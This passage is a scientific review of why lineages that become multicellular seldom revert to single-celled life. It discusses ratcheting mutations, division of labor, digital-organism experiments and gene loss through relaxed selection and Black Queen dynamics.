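In the 2016 model, a ratcheting mutation reduces fitness only in revertants. But many organisms pass through a single-celled stage in every life cycle, and the mutation would reduce their fitness each time. *Microbial evolution in changing environments* (Conlin 2018) includes a model of this problem that Conlin built with Ratcliff, Matthew Herron and Libby. In that model, a mutation can make groups more successful while making individual cells less competitive. Whether it spreads depends on how groups form.

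In an aggregative life cycle, cells grow alone and then clump together at random. Ratcheting mutations did not spread in this life cycle under any conditions that Conlin and his coauthors tested. A mutant bears the full loss of fitness while it is alone, but shares the benefit with whichever cells it joins. Even in the smallest groups compared, which had five cells, a rare mutant's advantage over its rivals is only about a fifth of the benefit. By the same equations, a mutation that lowers a lone cell's fitness by 5% would have to raise the group's fitness by more than 25% to spread in groups of five, and by more than 500% in groups of 100.

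When each group grows from one cell and later releases single cells, as the *Pseudomonas* mats do, every cell in a mutant group is a mutant, so the benefit is not diluted. The mutation spreads if it helps the group more than it harms the cell. For example, if it lowers a cell's fitness by 5% and raises its group's by 10%, mutants multiply by 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045 relative to their rivals in each cycle. If both effects are 5%, the figure is 0.9975 and the mutation slowly disappears.

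Ratcheting mutations spread most easily in lineages with no separate single-celled stage. Conlin and his coauthors modeled these as filaments of cells that grow and break into shorter filaments. Mutant and normal cells compete directly only in mixed filaments, which soon become rare because most fragments contain a single type. A mutation that helped the group could spread for at least some numbers of fragments, however much it harmed the cell. This result depends partly on the simplifying assumption that all filaments reach full size before any break, so filaments of slow-growing mutants reproduce no later than the others. Without this assumption, mutations harmful to the cell could still take over, but the analysis was more complicated.

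Animals, plants, brown algae and large fungi all develop clonally, as the model predicts for lineages that became complex. This is weak evidence for the model, because today's life cycles may differ from those of the first groups, and few fossils show how those groups reproduced.

An experiment with yeast avoids the problem by comparing both ways of forming groups in the same species. In *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023) evolved 20 populations of clonal snowflake yeast and 20 of "floc" yeast, whose cells stick to whatever cells they meet. Every day for 24 weeks, the populations grew and then underwent selection for fast settling. The evolved snowflakes had a 28% advantage over their ancestor during settling but only about 6% during growth. Floc yeast gained 24% during growth and had no reliable advantage during settling,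 even though they sank twelve times as fast as their ancestor when tested separately. In a mixture, evolved and ancestral floc cells ended up in the same clumps and sank together.

The experiment supports the claim that clonal groups are better at accumulating traits that help the group. A type 1 ratchet also requires those traits to harm cells living alone, and competitions between clusters cannot test whether they do. The snowflakes' small gain in growth suggests that at least some of their improvement did not require slower cell division.

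### Ratchets as broken tradeoffs

A tradeoff is a constraint that prevents an organism from doing well at two things at once. In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) argue that new collectives first do as well as they can within the tradeoffs they inherit, and that rarer mutations later let them escape those tradeoffs. For example, photosynthesis releases oxygen, which disables the enzyme that some cyanobacteria use to capture nitrogen. Some single-celled species photosynthesize by day and capture nitrogen by night, while certain filamentous species do both at once in different cells.

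Bourrat and colleagues apply this to the ratchet model's alternating environment, where a lineage cannot be the right type in both periods and the switching probability determines the compromise between them. They start with very rare switching and equal costs in both environments, and assume that mutations affecting the switch have much larger effects than those affecting the costs. The switching probability first rises to 0.2. Type 1 mutations then accumulate slowly, and once they have made group life more advantageous overall, switching declines again. If real lineages follow this course, young collectives in changeable environments should become better at reverting before they lose the ability, so a high reversion rate would poorly predict how stable a collective will eventually be.

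In this version of the model, type 1 mutations do not harm solitary cells. The fitness of I cells stays constant, and the gap closes because G cells get better at surviving the periods that favor solitary life. Competition between G and I cells depends only on the size of the fitness gap, but how the gap closed matters when something breaks up the groups and forces their members to live alone. A cell whose lineage had only become better at group life would then do as well as its solitary ancestor, while one whose lineage had accumulated harmful side effects would do worse.

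Bourrat and colleagues also explain why such side effects could accumulate unchecked. They argue that round yeast cells do best alone, but elongated cells pack better into a snowflake, so selection within clusters favors elongation. The clusters would evolve the same way if elongated cells also did better alone, but then there would be no ratchet.

### The assumed cost of group adaptations

The original model gives the strongest version of the effect, since every beneficial mutation in a G cell harms revertants by as much as it helps the group. If the harm were a quarter of the benefit, erasing an advantage of 0.1 would take eight average mutations instead of three. The comparison without ratcheting also favors G cells, because they improve slightly in the solitary-favoring environment while their revertants inherit none of the improvement. If revertants inherited the same fifth of the benefit,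 the gap between them would never close. A mutation that helps a cell use food more efficiently, for instance, might well benefit it both in a group and alone.

Libby and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show how common ratcheting mutations are. Besides cell death in yeast, they suggest one other candidate in the volvocine algae, which range from single cells to large spherical colonies. These algae grow and then divide several times in quick succession, and the best number of divisions for a small colony may not suit a cell living alone.

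The model also assumes that the effect of the mutation that switches a cell between types does not depend on the cell's other mutations, apart from the ratcheting effect itself. Ducrocq, Laporte and Daignan-Fornier (2026), in *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity*, found a strong dependence of this kind, called epistasis, in yeast. They mixed equal numbers of snowflakes and single cells that differed only in *ACE2*, the gene whose loss creates snowflakes, and neither type gained on the other in more than 100 generations. But when both strains also lacked *CLN3*, a gene that helps cells resume division after a period without food, the snowflakes rapidly took over.

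The advantage came from losing *ACE2*, not from clustering. When the experimenters created snowflakes by deleting five other genes and left *ACE2* intact, the clusters had no advantage. When they used sound waves to break up *ACE2*-deficient clusters, the separated cells still resumed division faster than cells with a working *ACE2*. Losing *ACE2* partly corrects the slow restart caused by losing *CLN3*, and clustering is a side effect.

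In such a strain, a cell that returned to solitary life by repairing *ACE2* would be at a disadvantage whenever food ran out and came back, but one that separated from its neighbors through some other mutation might not be. The fitness lost by reverting can therefore depend on which mutation causes the reversion, whereas the ratchet model treats all revertants of a lineage alike. The result shows that a mutation elsewhere in the genome can make a simple reversion harmful. It is not a complete example of a type 1 ratchet, because the experimenters deleted *CLN3* themselves and did not show that its loss would spread because it helped clusters. With *CLN3* intact, the clusters had no disadvantage in these conditions, whereas clusters in the earlier snowflake experiments had a disadvantage of about 10%.

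### Cell death in snowflake yeast

Apoptosis, in which cells actively kill themselves, is the most thoroughly studied candidate for a type 1 ratchet. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) selected yeast for fast settling, and several independent populations evolved both larger clusters and higher rates of apoptosis. Dead cells may be weak points where clusters break. In *Geometry Shapes Evolution of Early Multicellularity*, Libby, Ratcliff and colleagues (2014) used a model to show that extra cell death could benefit large clusters by making them smaller. Food reaches the cells of small clusters more easily, so the population grows faster.

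A solitary cell has no cluster to split, so a higher chance of dying should only harm it. In NASA's *How Did Multicellular Life Evolve?* (2017), Libby concludes that a cell leaving the group would be at a disadvantage. If the trait reduced solitary cells' fitness by 2%, for example, it would cancel a fifth of a revertant's 10% advantage.

All this depends on whether the deaths result from inherited changes in the cells or from conditions inside the cluster. Large clusters might accumulate toxic waste that kills some of their members. A revertant would escape the waste by leaving, so the deaths would favor reversion. Pentz, Taylor and Ratcliff (2015), in *Apoptosis in snowflake yeast*, investigated this question partly by creating single-celled yeast from snowflake genotypes. According to a later review, *Aspects of Multicellularity in Saccharomyces cerevisiae Yeast*, they showed that apoptosis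 evolved along with larger clusters and was not a direct effect of their size. That finding removes the most serious alternative explanation and makes it plausible that revertants would inherit the trait.

It is less certain that cell death evolved because it splits clusters. Ducrocq and colleagues think that snowflakes most probably break under mechanical strain as they grow, so clusters can reproduce without cell death, although dead cells might still affect when and where they break. The harm to solitary cells is also inferred, and Libby and colleagues write only that the trait is "presumably maladaptive" outside the group. They propose having strains with and without such a trait compete, both as clusters and as single cells. Strains with a ratcheting trait should win as clusters and lose as single cells. Selecting snowflake yeast for a return to single-celled life is a broader test,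 because it measures the combined effect of everything the clusters have evolved.

### Life cycles that need both stages

Neither ratchet would help an organism that has to keep switching between single-celled and group life. The slime mold *Dictyostelium* forms a group when food runs out but can colonize new places only as spores that release single cells. A mutation that ruined the solitary cells would therefore destroy the benefit of forming the group. Libby and colleagues exclude such organisms from their model by assuming that a lineage no longer needs a lasting single-celled form once it has become multicellular.

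Experiments with *Pseudomonas* confirm that selection can favor easier switching. In these experiments, lineages must alternate between forming a mat and releasing the solitary cells that start new mats. One lineage in an earlier experiment had evolved a genetic switch that made the change between stages fast and predictable. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* reports that lineages with the switch rarely went extinct in further rounds under the standard conditions, while those without it often died out, through failures at every stage of the cycle.

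The ratchet model's equations also support this, since they favor frequent switching when the two types are equally valuable, each in its own period. Type 2 ratchets should therefore be common only where solitary life is no longer a necessary stage. A collective such as a slime mold could last for a very long time without becoming harder to leave, because its solitary and collective stages both remain useful.

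### What the model leaves out about groups

Although the model is about groups, it never assigns a G cell to a particular cluster, and each G cell's fitness does not depend on its neighbors. The results can therefore apply to many kinds of collective, but the model leaves out why group life benefits cells and how physically difficult it is to leave. *Pseudomonas* mats are loose enough to release solitary cells often, whereas cells inside a rigid structure might be unable to get out even if they could live alone.

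Neighbors can also determine whether a solitary cell survives. Yeast breaks down table sugar outside its cells, so much of the resulting glucose and fructose drifts away. When cells are sparse, a single cell cannot capture enough sugar to grow, but a cluster can, because its members absorb sugar that others have released. A revertant with few cells nearby would therefore starve even if it carried no ratcheting mutations. In a dense culture, it could feed on sugar released by the clusters around it, and might do well until revertants became too common. A fixed *c* cannot represent a cost that changes with the number and kind of cells nearby.

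## Division of labor: why a specialist does badly alone

A cell that leaves a group loses whatever its neighbors were doing for it. The loss can be especially large under division of labor, in which members perform different tasks and rely on each other's output. Adam Smith estimated in 1776 that ten workers in a pin factory, each doing one or two of the 18 steps, made about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. He estimated that a worker doing every step alone would make fewer than 20, a drop of more than 99%.

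*Group Transformation* (Doulcier, Hammerschmidt and Bourrat, 2022) compares Adam Smith's pin factory with the volvocine algae. The single-celled *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* swims with two flagella but has to absorb them before it can divide, so it alternates between the two tasks. In its relative *Volvox carteri*, about 2,000 cells keep their flagella and never divide, while a few germ cells divide but have no flagella. The colony can swim and reproduce at the same time, but a swimming cell alone would leave no descendants.

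### Fitness as viability times fecundity

Richard Michod and his coworkers developed the standard model of this kind of specialization with these algae in mind. Each cell has a propensity to survive, called viability (*v*), and a propensity to reproduce, called fecundity (*b*). Its fitness is the product *vb*. If a proportion *v* of newborn cells reach adulthood and each adult leaves *b* offspring, the population multiplies by *vb* every generation. A cell with no viability or no fecundity has zero fitness, however high its other trait is.

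A group's viability is the average of its members' viabilities, its fecundity is the average of their fecundities, and its fitness is again the product of the two. Suppose a cell's viability and fecundity are (1, 0) if it specializes in survival, (0, 1) if it specializes in reproduction, and (0.4, 0.4) if it is a generalist.

| | Viability | Fecundity | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of generalists | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
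| Group with half its cells in each specialty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Lone generalist | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Lone survival specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lone reproduction specialist | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The fittest group consists entirely of cells that would fail alone. Michod called this the group covariance effect, because a group's fitness equals the average fitness of its cells minus the covariance between their viability and fecundity. Among identical generalists the covariance is zero, so the group's fitness is the same as the cells' average, 0.16. Among specialists the average is zero and the covariance is −0.25, so the group's fitness is 0.25, all of it from members making up for each other's weaknesses.

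Specialization wins here because a cell that splits its effort gets only 0.4 of each trait. If it got 0.5 of each, the two groups would tie, and at 0.6 the generalists would win with 0.36. Biologists call a tradeoff convex when a generalist gets less than 0.5 of each trait and concave when it gets more. The model assumes the tradeoff is linear or concave in small groups and becomes convex in large ones. In a large colony, a survival specialist that begins to invest in reproduction loses viability before it gains any fecundity. In the volvocine algae, for example, enlarged reproductive cells make the colony sink, so a big colony first has to invest in enough swimming cells to stay afloat. If that is right, a small colony might be able to break up without much harm when its larger descendants could not.

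### What it costs to leave

If a generalist achieves *g* in each trait, a group of generalists scores *g*². A group of specialists scores 0.25, so specialization is better whenever *g* is below 0.5. A cell that leaves the group of specialists and takes up both tasks again also scores *g*². It loses the fraction 1 − 4*g*² of the group's score, which is 4% if *g* is 0.49, 36% if *g* is 0.4 and 64% if *g* is 0.3. A group of generalists falls short of a group of specialists by the same fraction. The tradeoff that favors specialization therefore also determines how much a member loses by going back to doing everything, and this loss grows with the group's gain from dividing its labor.

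Group living would have to become more than 36% worse than solitary life, for some other reason, before lone generalists did better than the specialists. That threshold is high for a simple group. The disadvantage is 10% for snowflake yeast and 20% for the *Pseudomonas* mats, so a moderately convex tradeoff would be enough to hold either of them together.

The 36% loss also assumes that the departing cell can perform both tasks. A cell that leaves as a specialist has zero fitness. A lineage of fixed specialists therefore has to make two changes, separating its cells and restoring the missing task in each, and either change alone is harmful. If all the members of a clonal group become generalists again but stay together, fitness drops from 0.25 to 0.16. That drop remains 36% even when conditions have become worse for groups, because the new conditions reduce the fitness of both kinds of group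 by the same proportion. Division of labor can thus make successful revertants rarer as well as less fit.

Not every specialist loses as much. In the filamentous cyanobacterium *Anabaena*, the cells that capture nitrogen cannot divide, so they could not found a new filament. A photosynthetic cell could, because it can divide and produce every other cell type. The nitrogen-capturing cells sit 10 to 15 photosynthetic cells apart. Doulcier and colleagues point out that the model cannot represent this arrangement, because it uses simple averages and does not include cells' positions. The tradeoff can also disappear. The single-celled flagellate *Barbulanympha* can swim and divide at once, and a revertant that acquired the same ability would no longer need a partner for either task.

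### Why fitness is not transferred to the group

In *Evolution of Individuality During the Transition from Unicellular to Multicellular Life*, Michod (2007) treats the specialization of cells in survival or reproduction as part of a reorganization of fitness. He describes cells in his earlier papers as giving up their autonomy, with fitness passing from them to the group. The worked case seems to fit this description, because the specialists' fitness is zero and the group's has risen.

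Doulcier and colleagues object that fitness is a prediction of evolutionary success, and a prediction cannot be transferred from one thing to another. A type of cell with zero fitness should have died out, yet working somatic cells are alive. The cells of a body are also clones, so a liver cell is no fitter than a brain cell, just as a queen bee is no fitter than the workers who share her genes. Fitness appears to transfer because biologists compare values for two environments, one in which the cell lives alone and one in which it belongs to a group. When they calculate the fitness of cells and groups for the same environment, the two have to agree.

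When the generalists in the worked case become specialists, each cell's solitary score falls by 0.16, while the group's score rises by 0.09. The loss and gain are unequal, which is another reason not to call the change a transfer. Doulcier and colleagues think that cells shift investment from traits that help them live alone to traits that help them in a group.

Shelton and Michod have since proposed interpreting "cell fitness" as the fitness a cell would have without its group. Doulcier and colleagues accept this as a reasonable way to judge whether a transition has taken place, but not as an explanation of how it happened. This interpretation is the most useful one for studying reversion, because it makes the zero in the table a prediction of how a cell would do if tested alone.

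### Task switching in digital organisms

A lone *Chlamydomonas* handles its tradeoff by alternating between tasks. If switching wasted no time, it could give half its time to each task and reach (0.5, 0.5), the point at which specialization brings no benefit. If switching wasted a fifth of its time, it would reach only (0.4, 0.4), as in the worked case. More generally, a generalist that loses a fraction *s* of its time to switching scores (1 − *s*)² times what the specialists score.

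Heather Goldsby, Anna Dornhaus and colleagues tested whether such costs lead to division of labor in *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor and shifts in individuality* (2012). They used Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. The programs lived in groups and could perform several computational tasks, but lost time when they switched tasks. As the researchers increased the time lost, more groups evolved division of labor. Some groups coordinated by sending messages and others by position. In some groups, members divided up a single task, and one program used another's result as its input.

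Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues also tested group members alone. In many cases where switching tasks caused a long delay, programs that worked well in their group could no longer perform tasks. The delay alone cannot explain this, because it slows a generalist but not a program that performs only one task. The isolated programs failed because their instructions had evolved to run among other group members, for example by waiting for a message that no longer came.

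The experiment therefore separates two kinds of dependence that the viability–fecundity model combines. Removing the switching cost would restore a member that was only inefficient alone, but would not help one that needed its neighbors' messages. Repairing this second kind of dependence might take a single mutation if the program lacks a signal to start, but many if it has lost the instructions for a task.

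### Letting some cells do the damaging work

Metabolic work can damage the DNA of the cell that does it. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*, Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) proposed that this damage favors a division between germ cells, which found the next generation, and somatic cells, which do not. The researchers evolved populations of 400 multicellular digital organisms. The cells could evolve to perform computational functions that sped up the organism's reproduction but caused mutations in the cell performing them.

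When the damage was moderate, many organisms evolved somatic cells that did most of the work, while the germ cells stayed inactive and kept their genomes intact. Chase (2014), in *A Fool to Do Your Dirty Work?*, describes the usual order of events. At first every cell was a germ cell and none did any damaging work. Then germ cells in general began to do this work, and later only some of them did it. Finally, after they had already specialized, the working cells irreversibly lost the ability to found offspring. This loss did the organism little harm, because the working cells by then carried so many mutations that they would have made poor founders.

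Conlin, Goldsby and colleagues (2023), in *Division of labor promotes the entrenchment of multicellularity*, used the same tradeoff to study reversion directly. Their software, *AvidaMT*, simulates single-celled organisms (unicells) and many-celled ones (multicells). Each cell's genome is a program that controls both its work and its reproduction. An organism can collect the resources it needs to reproduce only if one of its cells performs one of nine kinds of metabolic work, each a simple logical operation on binary numbers.

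When a cell divides, its daughter either replaces a randomly chosen organism in the population and starts a new body there, or stays as part of the parent cell's body. Separate instructions control the two kinds of division. Unicells carry out only the first kind, and a lineage begins to become multicellular when mutations make its cells carry out the second as well. Cells in a multicell can also exchange messages with their immediate neighbors, and can enter a permanent state in which neither they nor their daughters can found new organisms.

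This makes reversion easy to define, since a lineage becomes unicellular again when its cells stop keeping their daughters. Conlin and colleagues judged entrenchment largely by how reversion affected fitness. Multicells often evolved reproductive division of labor, and unicellular revertants tended to have lower fitness than the differentiated multicells they came from. A unicell has no other cell to do the damaging work of collecting resources, so it has to do that work itself and then reproduce from the genome it has damaged.

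The sample settings supplied with *AvidaMT* give an idea of how much this might matter. They specify genomes of 100 instructions, each with a 0.0075 chance of mutating when the genome is copied. Ignoring insertions and deletions, about 47% of copies contain no mutation. If work doubled the mutation rate, only 22% would. A multicell with inactive germ cells could collect resources and still copy its germ genomes at the 47% rate, while a working unicell would fall to 22%. The doubling is only an illustration, and many mutations are harmless, but the difference recurs every generation.

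The handicap comes from the tradeoff, not from any defect in the revertants, so it should shrink if work stopped damaging genomes. A type 1 ratchet based on harmful side effects is different, because a revertant would suffer those effects in any environment where they mattered. The result concerns typical revertants, so in a large population, an unusual one that needed little metabolic work or copied itself more accurately could still succeed.

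In *The entrenchment of multicellularity*, a talk about this work and related experiments with snowflake yeast, Conlin reported that reversion mutations became more harmful and their availability changed. Both changes contributed to entrenchment and could happen over a relatively short time. Later mutations can block some of the genetic routes back to single-celled life, so a lineage that once had many ways to revert may be left with a few.

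### Somatic cells in engineered yeast

In the digital experiments, group living came first, and division of labor then made groups harder to leave. Wahl and Murray (2016), in *Multicellularity makes somatic differentiation evolutionarily stable*, found that group living also helps preserve division of labor. No natural single-celled species produces somatic cells, and one common explanation is that separate cells exchange nutrients too inefficiently for somatic cells to be worthwhile. Wahl and Murray suspected instead that single-celled species with somatic cells would be vulnerable to mutants that stopped making them but still benefited from those made by others.

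Researchers engineered strains of baker's yeast that differed only in whether the cells stayed together after dividing and whether they produced somatic cells. In the differentiating strains, germ cells occasionally turned into somatic cells permanently. The somatic cells secreted an enzyme that breaks down table sugar, and the resulting simpler sugars fed the germ cells around them. When the cells lived separately, mutants that produced no somatic cells had equal access to these sugars and could take over. In multicellular strains, the somatic cells mainly fed close relatives in their own clump, so the differentiating strains could withstand the mutants.

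These mutants are cheats, and the experiment did not select for a return to solitary life. But it suggests that if a clump's cells began to separate while still producing somatic cells, any nearby cell could use their sugar, and cells that produced no somatic cells would displace them. To return successfully, the lineage would also have to stop differentiating, but doing that first would deprive the clump of its sugar supply. This is the same two-step problem as in the viability–fecundity model, but here it arises in living cells as soon as division of labor exists, without any later adaptation to group life.

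### Specialization without a convex tradeoff

Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues (2020) showed that specialization can evolve under a concave tradeoff, where generalists do well, provided each cell shares with only a few others, as in the branching and threadlike bodies of many simple multicellular organisms. Specialization that evolves this way might not make leaving the group harmful.

Suppose, for example, that three cells sit in a row and each shares its viability equally among itself and the cells it touches. If all three are generalists at (0.55, 0.55), their total fitness is 3 × 0.55², or 0.91. If the end cells specialize in survival and the middle one in reproduction, the middle cell receives half a unit of viability from each neighbor, and the total is 1. If all three cells touched each other, the reproductive cell would receive only a third of a unit from each of the others, and the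 specialists' total would be 0.67, lower than the generalists' 0.91.

In the row, specialists average 0.33 per cell and a lone generalist scores 0.30, so a cell that leaves loses about 9%. That is much less than 36%, but it still equals what the group gained by specializing. *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, a reply to Yanni and colleagues, argues that division of labor always involves a group-level efficiency benefit, whatever the group's shape. If so, the dispute affects how much a cell is likely to lose by leaving, but not why it loses anything.

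The reply adds that cells need a way to coordinate who does what, which must evolve before division of labor or along with it. This may limit how often a group's shape was the factor that first favored specialization. A cell that leaves the group may also face another problem. If it takes its role from its neighbors' signals, it may adopt the wrong role without them.

### Cause or companion?

Differentiated organisms are also usually large, clonal and old, and each of these could make reversion rare by itself. Clonality is the hardest to separate from the other factors. According to *The clonality window* (2025), natural selection favors division of labor in Michod's tradeoff model only if group members are genetically identical, all else being equal. Clonal development also helps other group adaptations spread, including those that might act as type 1 ratchets. A survey that found differentiated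 lineages seldom revert would therefore not show that differentiation was the reason.

Entrenchment does not require division of labor. Conlin reported entrenchment in snowflake yeast, whose clusters have no separate class of reproductive cells. A group can also be worth joining without specialized work. *Adaptive evolutionary trajectories in complexity* analyzes groups whose outer cells shield the inner ones from stress. In that model, forming a group is beneficial if its cells give up less growth than *R* − ln(1 + *R*), where *R* is the number of inner cells per outer cell when the group forms. This limit is 0.31 when *R* is 1 and 1.61 when *R* is 3. Members lose nothing by separating once the stress has passed, whereas the benefit of dividing two tasks lasts as long as cells need both done.

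The case for a causal role rests mainly on Conlin and colleagues' experiment, because its mechanism is known. The simulation included the tradeoff, which multicells escaped by differentiating and unicells could not escape. Arithmetic in the worked case leads to the same conclusion. A stricter test would compare revertants from differentiated and undifferentiated multicells of the same size and age, then remove the damage caused by work. If division of labor is the cause, revertants from differentiated lineages should do worse at first and make up much of the difference once the damage stops. Any remaining handicap would have to come from something else that had evolved in the meantime.

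Division of labor may even explain why some groups formed. *Division of labour and the evolution of multicellularity* (2011) models pairs of cells for which sticking together has no benefit of its own. A pair of generalists can be at a saddle point, where fitness falls if both cells shift toward the same task but rises if they shift toward different ones. Selection for specialization then favors cells that stick together. In a lineage that became multicellular this way, leaving the group would have reduced a cell's fitness from the start.

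### Members that can change tasks

In the model, a member that can resume its missing tasks survives alone but loses the efficiency of specialization, which is 36% in the worked case. A solo test should therefore last long enough for a member to change roles. A cell that fails in its first hour alone might recover by the next day, but a short test would class it with cells that can never recover.

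Some cells change roles freely. Irreversibly differentiated somatic (body) cells can divide but produce only more somatic cells, and terminally differentiated cells cannot divide at all. Even complex organisms can avoid irreversible differentiation: many plants and some relatives of jellyfish turn somatic cells back into reproductive ones. *Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation* identifies three conditions under which irreversibility evolves in a model: changing cell type is costly, a small number of somatic cells already helps the organism considerably, and the organism is large enough. The first condition resembles the switching cost in Goldsby and Dornhaus's experiment, so a high cost of changing roles favors both specialists and making their roles permanent.

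Permanent roles reduce the number of cells that could start a lineage that returns to living alone. In *Volvox carteri*, a mutation in one of the 2,000 swimming cells disappears when that cell dies, and only the few germ cells can pass mutations on. The lineage may still have lost very little, because each germ cell carries the genes for flagella, which selection maintains because the colony has to swim. To live alone, a germ cell's descendants would each have to swim at some times and divide at others, as *Chlamydomonas* does. That might require changes in when genes are active, but flagella would not have to evolve again.

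A host cell and its mitochondria have no such reserve, because separate genetic lineages fill their roles, as *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* notes. A mitochondrion cannot take over its host's tasks because it lacks the genes for them. Even among relatives, the reserve covers only the abilities that some member still uses, and selection does not preserve an ability that the whole colony no longer needs.

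## How unused solitary abilities decay

Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans have to get it from food. In *A degenerative process underlying hierarchic transitions in evolution*, Deacon (2022) traces the difference to one gene. In 1994, Japanese researchers used the rat version of this gene to search the human genome and found a copy with large sections missing and several errors that stop it from working. The damage probably began at least 35 million years ago, when the ancestors of monkeys and apes began eating fruit. Fruit supplied the vitamin, so an animal with a broken gene did as well as one with a working gene.

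Unused solitary abilities can decay through what biologists call relaxed selection. Selection normally removes mutations that break a useful gene, because their carriers leave fewer offspring. Once food, a partner or a group supplies what the gene provided, the carriers no longer leave fewer offspring, and broken copies can spread. Relaxed selection can therefore destroy any solitary ability that group life makes unnecessary, which is one way contingent irreversibility can arise.

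### Loss through cost and loss through drift

Broken copies of a gene can replace working ones for two reasons. The working gene may slow growth, so that cells without it grow faster. Or it may make no difference, and broken copies can still take over by genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is.

An unused gene disappears much faster when keeping it lowers fitness than when losing it has no effect. Suppose that a mutation breaks the gene in one of every million cell divisions. If losing the gene raises fitness by 1%, the descendants of one mutant among 100,000 cells make up half the population after about 1,160 generations, provided chance does not eliminate them early. If losing it has no effect, a population takes about 690,000 generations to reach an even chance of having lost the gene. Population size hardly affects the second figure because, as *Simple mechanisms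 for the evolution of protein complexity* (Pillai, Hochberg and Thornton, 2022) explains, a large population produces more neutral mutations, but each is less likely to take over.

Drift is slow to eliminate any one unneeded gene, but it acts on all of them at once. If solitary life requires 100 genes that the group has made unnecessary, there is an even chance that at least one will be lost within about 7,000 generations, and that loss could be enough to prevent a return to solitary life.

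Population size affects whether natural selection can favor a small saving, because chance swamps small advantages in small populations. A saving of one part in 100,000 would matter in a population of billions of ocean bacteria, but not in one of 1,000 bacteria inside an insect.

### The Black Queen hypothesis

*Prochlorococcus*, a photosynthetic bacterium, dominates the nutrient-poor waters of the tropical oceans. According to *How mutualisms arise in phytoplankton communities*, it has the smallest genome of any free-living photosynthetic organism, with only about 1,700 genes in some strains. A smaller genome needs less nitrogen and phosphorus, which are scarce in these waters. One of the missing genes encodes catalase, an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide before it can damage the cell.

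In 2012, Jeffrey Morris, Richard Lenski and Erik Zinser proposed the Black Queen hypothesis to explain this loss. They named it after the queen of spades, the card that Hearts players try to avoid. *Prochlorococcus* can do without catalase because other microbes remove peroxide from the water they share. In the original hypothesis, these microbes were bacteria that feed on organic matter. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* suggests that other photosynthetic microbes also help, although nobody can now establish whether they did when *Prochlorococcus* lost the gene.

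The hypothesis applies to useful functions that are "leaky", meaning that some of the benefit escapes to neighbors. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* distinguishes this from cooperation. The helpers protect themselves and benefit others only as a side effect, so they need not be related to their neighbors or gain anything from them.

Whether a cell does better without the function depends on how much its neighbors supply. Suppose that making a protective enzyme lowers fitness by 2% and having no protection lowers it by 10%. A cell without the enzyme is fitter only if its neighbors prevent more than 80% of the harm. If having no protection were fatal, they would have to prevent more than 98%. Cells should therefore be slow to lose a vital function that reduces fitness only slightly, unless their neighbors supply it very reliably.

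The advantage of losing a function also shrinks as more cells lose it. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* explains that the loss stops being beneficial once the function becomes scarce, so some helpers always remain. With several leaky functions, the helpers for one may depend on other cells for the rest. If half of all lineages keep each of five functions, independently of the other four, only one in 32 keeps all five. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* cautions that gene loss does not guarantee stable coexistence among the resulting lineages.

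Black Queen dynamics have evolved in the laboratory, according to *The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis*, but the conditions they require can be hard to meet. In *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, researchers followed individual *E. coli* cells that could not make an amino acid and had to get it from normal neighbors. The neighbors leaked so little that the mutants grew poorly, and mutants that clustered together used up the little that was available. The mutants grew faster than normal cells only when the researchers added amino acids or when leakage passed a threshold.

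The Black Queen hypothesis explains dependence between different lineages better than dependence among the cells of a clonal body, which develops from one cell. In a clonal body, the daughters of a mutant cell stay beside it and share its defect, and a new body founded by a mutant has no unaffected cells to help it. A gene can therefore safely disappear only if the body no longer needs it or if something outside the body supplies its product.

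### Endosymbionts and mitochondria

A host can quickly become dependent on an endosymbiont, an organism that lives inside its cells. In 1966, the biologist Kwang Jeon noticed that bacteria had infected a laboratory strain of *Amoeba proteus*. The infection was harmful at first, but within a few years the surviving amoebae, each containing tens of thousands of bacteria, could not live without them. Later work in Jeon's laboratory found that newly infected amoebae almost stop making one of their essential enzymes within four weeks. The gene for it was intact but unused even in amoebae whose ancestors had carried the bacteria for decades. The bacteria apparently supplied the enzyme's product.

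Organisms in much older partnerships have lost the genes themselves. The bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola* lives inside special cells in aphids, and mothers pass it to their offspring. It has about 600 genes, while its free-living relative *E. coli* has more than 4,000. *Buchnera* still makes amino acids that aphids need and cannot get enough of from plant sap, but it has lost many of the genes for building its own cell surface.

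Selection on the aphids helps preserve *Buchnera*'s amino acid genes, because an aphid whose bacteria make too few amino acids leaves fewer offspring. Other genes have less protection. Each young aphid receives only a small sample of its mother's bacteria, so genetic drift can spread gene losses even when they are slightly harmful. *Buchnera* also rarely meets other bacteria from which it could acquire replacements. To live freely again, it would have to regain many genes, most of which would be useless without the others.

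The leprosy bacterium, *Mycobacterium leprae*, is at an earlier stage of this decay. It lives inside immune cells, and *Interactions in the microbiome* reports that its genome contains more than 1,000 pseudogenes, the recognizable remains of genes that no longer work. Many of these genes once helped the bacterium respire and break down nutrients.

Mitochondria have lost a larger share of their genes than either bacterium. Deacon cites estimates that they have lost up to 99% of the working genes of their bacterial ancestors, and that chloroplasts, the photosynthetic compartments of plant cells, have lost up to 98%. Many of these genes moved to the cell's nucleus. When a mitochondrion breaks open, a piece of its DNA can end up in the host's chromosomes. If the cell can make the protein from the new copy and deliver it to the mitochondria, the original becomes redundant and can decay. DNA rarely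 moves the other way, so the mitochondria gradually lose genes to the nucleus.

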